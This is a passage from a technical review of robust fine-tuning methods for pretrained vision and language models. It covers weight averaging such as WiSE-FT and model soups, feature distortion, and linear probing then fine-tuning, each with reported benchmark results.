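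Model soups, which Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, use the same property to average several fine-tuned models. Developers usually train many versions with different settings, keep the best and discard the rest. A uniform soup averages all the versions, while a greedy soup starts with the best one and adds others only if they improve performance on held-out data. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that the uniform soup of the 70 small CLIP models scored 79.9 percent on ImageNet and 51.4 percent under distribution shift, while the greedy soup scored 81.0 and 50.7. The single model with the best ImageNet accuracy scored 80.4 and 48.0.

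WiSE-FT gets a similar OOD result from a single fine-tuning run. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that it raised the accuracy of a model of the same size from 44.2 to 52.4 percent under shift, with 76.6 percent on ImageNet. The soup's ImageNet score is higher partly because some of the models averaged into it were trained with strong data augmentation (altered copies of the training images).

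A soup may gain robustness in a similar way to an average that includes the pretrained model, even though the pretrained model is not one of its ingredients. When several fine-tuning runs change the weights in different directions, the average of those changes is smaller than a typical one, so the soup also tends to lie closer to the pretrained model than its ingredients do.

Averaging fine-tuned models doesn't always improve them. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged all 2,415 possible pairs of the 70 models, using a rule that moves the result closer to the pretrained weights the more the two models' updates disagree. Many merged models did worse than the better model in the pair on both ImageNet and the shifted sets. Pairs that improved on both tended to have made similar changes to their weights. The layer-by-layer evidence for this comes from only one pair that merged well and one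 that merged badly, but a soup of models chosen for similarity alone also did about as well as the usual greedy soup.

### Complementary errors and confidence

Wortsman and colleagues think the gain occurs because the two models make different mistakes and each is more confident where it is more reliable. They tested this on the version that trains only a new head, where averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs. Zero-shot CLIP and CLIP with a trained head often disagreed in cases where one of them was right, more often than two heads trained on different halves of ImageNet did.

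They then measured confidence as the gap between a model's highest and second-highest class scores. The gap was larger for the trained head on ImageNet and for the zero-shot head under shift. A more confident model has more influence on an average. Consistent with this, when the two models disagreed, the average matched the trained head more often on ImageNet and the zero-shot head more often on every shifted set except ImageNetV2, the one most like ImageNet.

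This would explain how one fixed α can suit both kinds of data. But the measurements don't directly cover full fine-tuning, where the gains are larger. They also can't account for images that both models get wrong and the average gets right.

### Spreading reliance over more shortcuts

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, sorted test images by whether the pretrained, fine-tuned and averaged CLIP models classified them correctly. In all five ImageNet variants, there was a substantial share of images that only the averaged model got right. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, this share was larger than the averaged model's accuracy gain over the better of the other two, so the averaged model must also have misclassified some images that the better model got right.

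Their explanation starts with an example of dogs, cows and camels. In the training data, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. One model has learned to use the animal's shape and the background, and another its shape and fur. Both then see a brown dog on grass. The first model's scores for dog, cow and camel are (0.4, 0.6, 0), because it has learned to associate grass with cows. The second model's are (0.4, 0, 0.6), because it has learned to associate brown fur with camels. Both models are wrong, but the average of their scores is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), which correctly ranks dog highest. Both models use shape, so its contribution stays at 0.4, while each shortcut's contribution is halved.

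Lin and colleagues then consider a slightly larger case with four core features and six shortcuts. Each of two models has learned two of the core features and three of the shortcuts, with no overlap. Each feature adds one point to the class it indicates. Under shift, each shortcut independently loses its link to the label with probability p and then indicates one of three classes at random.

Suppose p is 1, so that every shortcut is random. In a single model, the core features give the right class two points, and the three shortcuts can fall in 27 equally likely ways:

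- In 2 of the 27, all three shortcuts indicate the same wrong class, which wins by three points to two.
- In 6 of the 27, two shortcuts indicate one wrong class and the third indicates the other. The result is a two-all tie, which random noise settles wrongly half the time.
- In the other 19, the right class wins.

The error rate is (2 + 3)/27, or 18.5 percent. When the two models' outputs are averaged, the right class starts with four points, and at least four of the six shortcuts have to indicate the same wrong class even to force a tie. That brings the error rate down to 35/729, or 4.8 percent. For any p, the error is 5p³/27 for a single model and 2p⁵/81 + 17p⁶/729 for the average. (The paper prints p³/9 for the single model, which doesn't match the count above, but the average still comes out well ahead.)

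On this account, the averaged model still uses shortcuts. It uses six where each original used three, and it does better because shortcuts that fail independently seldom point to the same wrong answer. If they all pointed to the same wrong class, the benefit would disappear, because six shortcuts would outweigh the averaged model's four core features just as three outweigh two in each original. Averaging should therefore help more on varied natural shifts than on a test like Waterbirds, where a single known shortcut misleads and both models may rely on it.

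An experiment with artificial images supports this. Lin and colleagues made handwritten-digit images with 32 coloured patches, each of which worked as a shortcut, and trained two networks on them from different random starts. At a moderate shift, the networks scored 71.1 and 71.8 percent, and averaging their outputs gave 78.6 percent. At the strongest shift, they scored 26.0 and 26.6 percent, and averaging gave only 29.3 percent. With one patch instead of 32, averaging helped little because both networks had learned the same shortcut.

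These networks had no pretraining, and the team averaged their outputs rather than their weights, so the experiment supports the arithmetic more than the claim about CLIP. The evidence that the two CLIP models use different features is a set of heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced each model's output. Shortcuts also aren't needed to explain cases where only the average is right. If one model mistakes a jaguar for a leopard, the other mistakes it for a cheetah, and both rank jaguar second, the average can be right even if neither model used background or texture.

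The theory may also explain why averaging weights often works better under shift than averaging outputs. Averaging outputs gives a feature that both models have learned twice the influence of a feature that only one has learned. Averaging weights gives it four times the influence, because the shared feature is strengthened once in the features and again in the head. This helps if the shared features are mostly core features, but it equally strengthens any shortcut that both models have learned.

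### The overconfident fine-tuned model

Two models' errors can cancel only if neither model dominates the average. Lin and colleagues found that fully fine-tuned CLIP is badly overconfident on shifted data. On ImageNet-A, it was right 37 percent of the time but assigned its answers an average probability of more than 70 percent. Zero-shot CLIP's confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

This seems to contradict the finding that the zero-shot model is more confident under shift, but the two teams measured different things. Wortsman and colleagues compared score gaps in a model with only a new head, while Lin and colleagues looked at probabilities from a fully fine-tuned model. If the fully fine-tuned model is too confident under shift, relative confidence can't explain why averaging works there, and averaging works despite that overconfidence.

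Lin and colleagues' remedy, BANG (balanced averaging), uses two standard techniques during fine-tuning to keep the model's confidence down. Label smoothing sets the target for the right class at, say, 80 percent instead of 100 and divides the rest among the other classes. Mixup trains the model on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. The results below are for ViT-B/16, in percent.

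| Method | ImageNet (ID) | Average over the five OOD variants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning with both techniques | 82.9 | 56.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 63.0 |
| BANG with both techniques | 81.6 | 64.9 |

The two techniques also improve the fine-tuned model itself, so that improvement, rather than a better balance between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights, could explain BANG's 1.9-point gain over WiSE-FT. To check, the team divided the weights of an ordinary fine-tuned model by a constant before averaging, which reduces its influence without retraining. This nearly matched BANG. Choosing a lower α doesn't seem to be enough, since the best of the four values that Tan and colleagues tried on the same CLIP model reached only 63.5 percent.

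### Where averaging fails

Averaging can stop working if the fine-tuning method changes. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with extra images partly covered with patches from other images, and trained it to produce the same features for these images as the pretrained model did. Even before averaging, the resulting model was more robust than WiSE-FT, with 53.1 percent accuracy under shift. Averaging it with the pretrained model at α = 0.5 did not improve both ID and OOD accuracy, although it does after ordinary fine-tuning. Only values of α close to 1 raised OOD accuracy, and they lowered ID accuracy somewhat.

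Xiao and colleagues suggest that their training may have taken the model out of the basin it shared with the pretrained one. Alternatively, the model may have had less to gain from averaging because the training had already made it imitate the pretrained model's features, so the two complemented each other less. A dip in accuracy between the two models would favour the first explanation, and a smooth decline would favour the second.

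A weak pretrained model is another likely cause of failure, but the evidence conflicts. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) applied averaging at 0.5 to models fine-tuned by several methods. Averaging helped all of them on DomainNet, where zero-shot CLIP does well, but hurt them on the iWildCam wildlife photographs, where zero-shot CLIP does poorly. However, Wortsman and colleagues had reported a 6.2-point gain on iWildCam, also from a weak zero-shot model. A low zero-shot score is therefore a reason to test the average before using it, but it doesn't rule out a benefit.

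Speech recognition gives a clearer negative result. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) averaged a fine-tuned speech recogniser with its original version at five values of α from 0.3 to 0.7. On the main held-out test, the error rate rose steadily as the weights moved back towards the original. On a second test of performance on different data, the averaged model's error rate was 8.71 percent, between the two models' rates of 7.95 and 9.18. Averaging produced a usable model there, but it never beat both of the models being averaged, whereas on ImageNet it had.

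### Keeping some parts of the change and not others

WiSE-FT shrinks every part of the fine-tuning update by the same factor. Several later methods shrink some parts more than others, or build the shrinking into training. In *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024) froze CLIP's weights and trained small added matrices called adapters. Multiplying the adapters by α before merging them into the network has the same effect as WiSE-FT, without storing two full models. On ViT-B/32, this step alone added 5.8 points under distribution shift and slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy. Their complete method scored 78.9 percent under shift on the large CLIP model, compared with 76.9 for WiSE-FT at the same ImageNet accuracy, but it also includes a different loss function and two other forms of averaging.

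Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' method, MonoSoup, works on an already fine-tuned model. It splits each layer's update into a few strong directions, which account for most of the change, and many weak ones, and gives each group its own coefficient. Removing the weak directions did no harm on a set of 20 mostly small tasks. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, however, removing them lowered both ID and OOD accuracy, even when the remaining directions held 95 percent of the update's energy (the sum of the directions' squared strengths).

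MonoSoup raised OOD accuracy for all 70 small CLIP models. The model that was worst under shift gained 6.1 points, and the best gained 0.2. Because the two coefficients add up to 1, MonoSoup also shrinks the whole update, so part of this gain probably has the same source as WiSE-FT's. The uneven treatment of the update also seems to help, since applying WiSE-FT after MonoSoup gave better combinations of ID and OOD accuracy than WiSE-FT alone.

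### Language models

In language models, researchers have mostly used averaging to recover abilities other than shortcut robustness. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies models that are allowed several attempts at each maths problem. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, and Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. If a model solves a problem with probability ρ on each attempt, its Pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ. Suppose one model has a 50 percent chance of solving each problem on every attempt, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a Pass@1 of 50 percent, but Pass@4 is about 94 percent for the first model and 50 percent for the second.

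Fine-tuning pushed models towards the second pattern. As training went on, Pass@1 rose, but Pass@k for larger k soon began to fall because the models increasingly repeated the same solution. Dang and colleagues averaged the final model with a version saved early in fine-tuning, usually after one epoch, rather than with the pretrained model. With a suitable α, the average had a higher Pass@1 than the final model and a higher Pass@k than the early one. These results show that averaging can restore variety in a model's answers, but most of the tests used problems like those in the training data, so they don't measure robustness to a misleading cue.

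Other results on language models are more modest:

- *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on maths problems. Averaging worked better in combination with the paper's own method, which gives easy training examples more weight, than it did alone.
- *A Tropical Geometry View of Forgetting* (2026) compared averaging with methods that restrict the updates during training, using the language model OPT-1.3b. For the same amount of forgetting, the restricted models learned slightly more, but over three runs the differences were too small to be statistically significant.
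- Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues applied MonoSoup to a small Qwen3 model fine-tuned on maths and science questions, and scores rose by 0.7 to 1.9 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had already raised the scores on all five of these tests, so MonoSoup had no loss to repair there. The team also ran tests in other languages and on general knowledge, where fine-tuning had eroded the model's abilities. They report that MonoSoup restored these, and that its average across languages was higher than the pretrained model's.

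### Robot policies

Averaging has had larger effects in robotics. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with a general-purpose robot policy, a network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. They fine-tuned it on two new tasks, wiping a whiteboard and putting plates in a drying rack, using about 50 and 100 demonstrations recorded in a single setting. Policies fine-tuned by ordinary methods succeeded 70 to 80 percent of the time in that setting, but 30 to 50 percent of the time on average with new objects, backgrounds or camera positions. After averaging with the original policy, success in the new conditions was above 60 percent for the plates and close to 80 percent for the whiteboard. The team chose α by testing it in one altered scene and then measured success in two others, so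 the choice of α used some information about the shift.

Yadav and colleagues found that averaging improved OOD success more when the policy had been pretrained on more data. They compared policies pretrained on about 20,000 robot recordings, about 76,000, and the same 76,000 plus a larger private collection. Results in the original setting were similar for all three. The pattern fits the idea that the average draws on what the model learned in pretraining, although the team says it does not fully understand why averaging works.

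Their simulated tasks are also a partial exception to the rule that the pretrained model must already be able to do the task. With α close to 0, the policy almost never succeeded, yet values nearer to 1 did better in altered scenes than the fine-tuned policy. The pretrained policy evidently helped with a task it couldn't complete, though it already controlled the same kind of robot, so its outputs had the right form. In these simulations, averaging only the language-model part of the policy worked about as well as averaging all of it.

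A single α doesn't work for every robot model. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) starts with a model that can describe images in words but loses that ability when fine-tuned to control a robot. Merging the two versions with one coefficient for the whole network, or one per layer, didn't produce a model that could do both. The method needed separate coefficients for finer components. This task is harder than Yadav and colleagues' because the original model has never produced robot actions, and the merged model must produce two different kinds of output.

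## Feature distortion and training the head first (from 2022)

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation for the damage that weight averaging repairs. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained network usually gives it a new head with random weights. The head's first predictions are wrong, and training corrects them by changing the head and the features at the same time. Kumar and colleagues argue that this causes the damage because the features change for inputs that resemble the training data but stay much the same for other inputs, so no single head suits both.

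The proposed remedy, LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning), is to train the head first with the features frozen, and then train the whole network starting from that head. Developers had already used the two steps as a rule of thumb, though not to preserve robustness.

### How the features become distorted

Kumar and colleagues proved their result for a very simple network. It takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and multiplies it by a matrix B to get k features. The head v combines the features into one number, so the prediction is vᵀBx. The network has no nonlinear steps, but its training is still hard to analyse because v and B multiply each other. Many combinations of v and B fit the training data perfectly, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

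Write the training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and their labels as Y. The training loss is ‖XBᵀv − Y‖², and its gradient with respect to B is

2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

Because of the X at the end, every change to B is a combination of training inputs. If an input u is at right angles to all of them, so that Xu = 0, its features, Bu, never change during training, while the features of the training inputs do. This uneven change is called feature distortion. If training had doubled all the features, halving the head's weights would cancel the effect, but a change in only some directions can't be corrected so easily.

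The head and the features can't change independently. The gradient for each contains the other, and if the training steps are very small, vvᵀ − BBᵀ keeps its starting value. Earlier work had established this property, known as balancedness. So a head that starts far from the right value can't reach it without a matching change in the features.

### A case in two dimensions

Suppose each input has two coordinates and the right answer is their sum, so the true weights are (1, 1). Pretraining has produced one feature, B = (1, 1)/√2, or about (0.71, 0.71), which matches the true weights except in scale. The head is a single number v. The only training example is (1, 0), with label 1. The OOD test example is (0, 1), also with label 1.

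Linear probing does not change B. Fitting the training example requires v × 0.71 = 1, so v becomes 1.41. At (0, 1) the model then predicts 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, which is correct, and it is also correct for every other input.

Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes v and the first coordinate of B, which we can call B₁. The second coordinate, B₂, stays at 0.71 because the training input is zero there. If e is the current error, vB₁ − 1, then v changes at a rate of −2eB₁ and B₁ at a rate of −2ev. It follows that v² and B₁² both change at a rate of −4evB₁, so the difference between them stays at its starting value of −1/2. Training stops when vB₁ = 1. Combining the two conditions gives

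B₁²(B₁² − 1/2) = 1

The solution is B₁ = 1.13 and v = 0.88. The model now fits its training example perfectly, but at (0, 1) it predicts 0.88 × 0.71 = 0.62 instead of 1. Because B₁ grew along with the head v, the model fit the training example before v was large enough to make v × B₂ equal 1.

Stopping earlier would not help, because the prediction at (0, 1) rises steadily from 0 to 0.62 during fine-tuning. A better starting head helps, and starting from v = 1 raises the final prediction to 0.80. LP-FT starts from the linear probe's value of 1.41, where the error and both gradients are zero, so fine-tuning leaves the weights unchanged and the model stays correct on every input.

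### The general result

Kumar and colleagues' main theorem puts a floor under the OOD error of full fine-tuning, and the floor holds at every moment of training:

√L_OOD ≥ √σ_min(Σ) × [ (cos θ_max(R₀, S⊥) / √k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ]

- L_OOD is the average squared error on OOD inputs.
- Σ describes how the OOD inputs spread over the possible directions, and σ_min(Σ) measures the spread in the direction where it is smallest.
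- R₀ contains the directions to which the pretrained features respond, and S⊥ the directions missing from the training data. The cosine of the largest angle between them measures their overlap. It is zero if the training data fully cover some direction that the features use.
- k is the number of features, and ‖w\*‖ is the length of the true weight vector.
- φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²| measures how badly the starting head v₀ matches the ideal head v\*.
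- ε is the distance between the pretrained features and ideal ones.

In the two-dimensional case, if the OOD inputs spread evenly over both coordinates, the right-hand side comes to 0.24. The left-hand side is 0.38 at the end of training. (The theorem formally requires a few more dimensions than this case has, but the floor holds here anyway.)

In the proof, the features for directions outside the training data never change, so the model can get inputs in those directions right only if its head comes close to v\*. But if the head started far from v\*, balancedness means that moving it there also changes the features for the training directions a lot, and the head is then wrong for those. The model therefore makes errors on one set of inputs or the other.

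The lower bound on fine-tuning's error has a minus sign in front of ε, so worse pretrained features make the bound lower. ε is subtracted because the errors in the features and the errors from fine-tuning could happen to cancel. Kumar and colleagues consider this very unlikely, but their proof can't rule it out, so the lower bound doesn't mean that fine-tuning works better with bad features.

Two related results compare full fine-tuning with linear probing. As the pretrained features approach perfection, linear probing's OOD error becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's. On ID data, fine-tuning does better whenever the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them to fit the data and linear probing can't.

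The guarantee for LP-FT is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues proved that it keeps the OOD error at zero if the pretrained features are perfect, but in that case a linear probe alone also has zero error. For imperfect features, they proved a lower bound on the OOD error of fine-tuning from a bad head, which shows that a bad head is harmful. They proved no upper bound for a good head, so the theory doesn't show that starting with one is enough to keep the error low.

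### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way by comparing the three methods on ten shifts. For ImageNet, they used a CLIP model, ViT-B/16, with a new head. For the other datasets, they used ResNet-50 networks, most of them pretrained on unlabelled ImageNet images using MoCo-v2. The table gives accuracies in percent. The LP-FT figure in the last row is calculated from the overall average.

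| Test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ID accuracy | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Average OOD accuracy | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet: sketches, then photographs, clip art and paintings | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Living-17: some kinds of animal, then related kinds | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| Entity-30: the same idea with 30 broader classes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| CIFAR-10, then STL (a similar dataset from another source) | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
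| CIFAR-10, then CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Satellite images: North America, then Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet, then V2, R, Sketch and A (average) | 48.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |

The linear probe beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the two test sets most like the original data. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns inputs that differ a lot from the training data. LP-FT had the highest accuracy on nearly every shift. It trailed the probe only on Entity-30, where the difference was within the margin of error.

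DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for most of the average gap between fine-tuning and the probe, about 60 of the 69 points when the ten results are added up. On DomainNet, fine-tuning also did worse than the probe on ID data (84.5 percent against 89.4), so that result does not show a trade of robustness for accuracy. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of around 20,000 images may have been too small.

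To test whether fine-tuning did worse only because it went on too long, the team chose each method's settings, including when to stop fine-tuning, by OOD accuracy. Average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3 percent for fine-tuning and 67.1 percent for the probe. Fine-tuning moved ahead only on the satellite images.

Freezing the pretrained features is an advantage only if they are good, as the theory requires. With a weaker network from an earlier version of MoCo, fine-tuning beat the probe on Living-17 both ID (96 percent against 92) and OOD (71 against 66).

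LP-FT improves effective robustness as well as OOD accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the team compared two partly trained networks that both scored 97.2 percent on ID data. The one trained by LP-FT scored 90.2 percent on STL, while the one trained by ordinary fine-tuning scored 81.8 percent. However, none of the ten tests sets a known shortcut against a core feature. The shift from black bears to polar bears, for example, mainly presents the model with new kinds of input.

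The size of LP-FT's advantage is less certain than its direction. On ImageNet, the team tried learning rates for LP-FT's second stage that were a tenth of those they tried for ordinary fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues had found that a lower learning rate preserves more robustness by itself, so some of the 12-point gain there may come from the learning rate rather than from training the head first. Kumar and colleagues write, however, that their comparisons were not particularly sensitive to the learning rate. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with the same kind of pretrained network and got a different result on STL, where full fine-tuning scored 89.6 percent and LP-FT scored 87.8. Compared with the original experiment, LP-FT did somewhat worse and full fine-tuning did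 much better.

### How far the features moved

The theory also predicts that features change more for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. Kumar and colleagues measured the distance between each image's features before and after training. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved them by an average of 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. Across five datasets and two training methods, the ID figure was higher in every comparison except fine-tuning on satellite images, or nine of ten.

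On Living-17, the OOD features moved less than the ID features, as the theory predicts, but they still moved 89 percent as far. That difference is much smaller than in the simple network, where features outside the training directions don't move at all. Real photographs of unfamiliar animals evidently share most of their directions with photographs of familiar ones, so the strict version of the mechanism can apply to only a small part of the change.

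The prediction that LP-FT changes features less held up much better. LP-FT moved the features of ID images about 9 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did on the satellite images, about 30 times less on CIFAR-10 and about 1,000 times less on DomainNet. On some datasets, then, the second stage of LP-FT hardly changes the features, and the final model is close to a linear probe. This may be why LP-FT beats the probe by a point or less on DomainNet and Living-17. It beat the probe by 5.6 points on STL, after fine-tuning on a dataset where the frozen features worked less well.

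### How long to train the head

A good head can protect the pretrained features, but Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) found in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* that the head can be trained for too long. They did not assume that the pretrained features are already the best ones for the new task, and when better ones exist, some change to the features is useful.

In their analysis, the amount of change depends on how wrong the model still is when full fine-tuning begins. For each training example, they take the gap between the right answer, e_y, and the model's predicted probabilities, p₀. They call the average size of this gap the initial energy and show that, under some approximations, it limits how far the features z can move:

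average ‖z_end − z_start‖ ≤ c × average ‖e_y − p₀‖

A head trained until it gets every training example right leaves almost no prediction error to drive changes in the features, so they barely move. A random head leaves a lot of error, and because it is still changing quickly, it pushes the features in inconsistent directions. With a partly trained head, the features mostly stretch along their existing directions, which can separate the classes better without rearranging everything. In an experiment with an ImageNet-pretrained network fine-tuned on STL, stopping the head's training early gave better validation accuracy than either skipping it or running it to the end.

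To check that the features differ, Ren and colleagues trained seven networks that varied only in how long the head had trained alone, then paired every head with every network's features, making 49 combinations. When a network's head had trained alone briefly or not at all, its features did not work with heads from the other networks. Among networks whose heads had trained alone for longer, this mismatch almost disappeared. These experiments measured performance on the new task, so the best time to stop training the head alone could be different for robustness.

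*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) also argues that preparing the head is only part of the solution, because LP-FT delays feature distortion without fully preventing it. It proposes a lower learning rate for the inner layers, so that the head can adapt as the features change throughout training. It proves that a two-layer ReLU network can learn a new feature with this method if it has enough training data. Kumar and colleagues had tried something similar on Living-17 by making the head's learning rate ten times higher. OOD accuracy rose from 77.7 to 80.4 percent, still below LP-FT's 82.6.

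### Language models and the size of the head

The original theory covers linear networks, and the original experiments use images. In *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, Tomihari and Sato (2024) extend both to RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They use the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which approximates a network's training by assuming its outputs respond linearly to small changes in its weights. Under this approximation, they also derive Kumar and colleagues' result that the features of inputs at right angles to the training data stay fixed.

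They also found a second reason why LP-FT changes features less. Let V₀ be the head at the start of full fine-tuning, δᵢ the gap between the right answer and the prediction for training example i, and η the learning rate. The kernel Θ describes how much a step that changes example i's features also changes those of another input. Then:

change in features = η Σ Θ V₀ᵀ δᵢ

change in scores = η Σ (P + V₀ Θ V₀ᵀ) δᵢ

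P is the part of the change that comes from training the head, and the rest comes from the features. V₀ appears once in the first formula and twice in the second, so if the head is ten times larger, a given step moves the features ten times as far, but the resulting change in the scores is a hundred times as large. The network can therefore make the same correction to the scores while moving the features only a tenth as far.

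Linear probing produces very large heads because the usual training loss keeps falling as the scores for the right answers grow, and with frozen features only the head can raise those scores. On RTE, a small entailment dataset, the head's size grew from 0.78 to 31 during probing but hardly changed during ordinary fine-tuning. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the heads before full fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes. LP-FT still changed the features less than ordinary fine-tuning with a head of the same size, so the accuracy of the starting head matters too.

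The same effect appeared with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. On RTE, the features moved by 10.6 under LoRA alone and by 4.6 when the head was trained first.

A large head also makes a model overconfident. On RTE, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence band was 64 percentage points after LP-FT and 53 after ordinary fine-tuning. Temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant, reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points. It doesn't change which answer scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

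The analysis covers a single pass through the training data. Its explanation connecting head size to feature movement depends on the linear approximation, although the measurements of both do not. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that earlier work of this kind did not measure how closely real fine-tuning follows that approximation.

LP-FT may also help language models by making training runs more alike. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) applied it to BERT on MNLI, where ordinary fine-tuning runs can end up in separate loss basins with different scores on HANS. LP-FT greatly reduced this separation. Training a head on frozen features is a convex problem, so every run begins full fine-tuning from about the same point. The paper suggests that part of LP-FT's advantage may come from avoiding certain basins. Because the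 runs are more alike, combining several LP-FT models also brings a smaller gain.

Other work gives the broader advice to change less of the model. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a workshop presentation on language and image models, recommends LP-FT and methods that train only parts of the model, such as the embedding layer. *FACT* (2026), a paper on choosing a small set of images to label for fine-tuning, cites feature distortion as a reason not to update all the weights at once when labels are scarce.

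### A test with a known shortcut

Trivedi and colleagues tested the methods directly on a shortcut. They assigned a digit to each CIFAR-10 class, such as 2 for birds, and joined each image to a handwritten digit. The CIFAR-10 image determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95, 99 or 100 percent of the time in the training data. For testing, they replaced the CIFAR-10 images with STL images, using matching digits in one version and random digits in another.

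A digit is much easier to recognise than a bird, and neural networks tend to rely on simple cues (simplicity bias). The table shows percent accuracy with matching digits, then with random digits.

| Matching digits in training | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 91.6 / 79.1 | 98.1 / 60.2 | 97.9 / 84.2 |
| 99% | 93.9 / 78.6 | 99.3 / 36.3 | 94.8 / 78.1 |
| 100% | 95.1 / 77.0 | 97.9 / 27.0 | 95.9 / 75.5 |

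Full fine-tuning made the networks rely far more on the digit than linear probing did. With 95 percent matching, the fully fine-tuned network lost 38 points when the digits were randomised, and the linear probe lost 12. With 100 percent matching, the losses were 71 and 18. LP-FT stayed close to the probe in every case. These results are direct evidence about shortcut reliance, which Kumar and colleagues could not get from their ten shifts.

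Pretraining still gave the fully fine-tuned networks some protection. A network trained from random weights scored only 18 percent on random digits in the 95 percent condition and about 11 percent, near chance, in the 100 percent condition.

Changing the features somewhat was useful when the training data contained enough exceptions. With 5 percent of the digits mismatched, LP-FT beat the probe on random digits by 5 points. With 1 percent or none, it did slightly worse than the probe. With no mismatches, the training data doesn't show whether the label refers to the digit or the picture. The frozen features probably favoured the picture because the network had learned them from ImageNet photographs. A linear probe could also easily pick up a shortcut that such features already represent well, like grass or water in the background, and LP-FT would then start from a head that relies on it.

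Trivedi and colleagues recognise this danger. If the first head already fits the training data using a simple cue, the second stage gets little signal to learn anything else. They therefore made the first stage harder, for example by perturbing the features in the directions that most changed the head's answers. On the digit test with random digits, their variants scored at least 2 points higher than ordinary LP-FT. On real data, the best variant raised average OOD accuracy after CIFAR-10 training from 86.8 to 89.0 percent, but none made much difference on Living-17 or DomainNet. The variants moved the features about as far as ordinary LP-FT did, so reduced distortion can't explain their gains.

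### Why a good starting head is not enough

CLIP is a harder test of the theory because its caption-based head already works. Full fine-tuning from that head still lowered the OOD accuracy of Wortsman and colleagues' large CLIP model. In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) compared three starting heads on the same CLIP model, ViT-B/16: the caption-based head, a linear-probe head and an all-zero head. They fine-tuned on ImageNet and tested on four of its variants, then fine-tuned on DomainNet's photographs and tested on its four other kinds of image. Accuracies are in percent.

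| CLIP model | ImageNet (ID) | Variants (OOD) | DomainNet photographs (ID) | Other kinds of picture (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.2 | 59.3 | 82.5 | 58.3 |
| Linear probe | 78.6 | 54.4 | 86.0 | 47.5 |
| Fine-tuned from the caption-based head | 82.8 | 57.1 | 88.5 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuned from a head of zeros | 83.1 | 55.6 | 87.7 | 53.0 |
| LP-FT | 82.1 | 53.3 | 86.7 | 46.0 |

Starting from the caption-based head gave the best OOD accuracy, but the model still lost 2.2 points on the ImageNet variants and 3.6 on DomainNet. LP-FT did worst, and on DomainNet it scored 7 points below a model that started with essentially no head.

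Most of LP-FT's drop in accuracy on the ImageNet variants occurred while the features were still frozen, so feature distortion can't explain it. Replacing the caption-based head with a trained one lowered accuracy by 4.9 points, and full fine-tuning then lowered it by another 1.1. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reported a similar effect from using a trained head.

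In the simple network, if the features are perfect, a head that fits the training data is also correct on all other inputs, so in-distribution data are enough to find it. With CLIP, the linear-probe head fits ImageNet better than the caption-based head but does worse on most of the variants. A "well aligned" head can therefore mean one that is accurate on the fine-tuning data, which keeps the features from moving much, or one that is accurate on a wider range of inputs, and linear probing selects only for the first kind.

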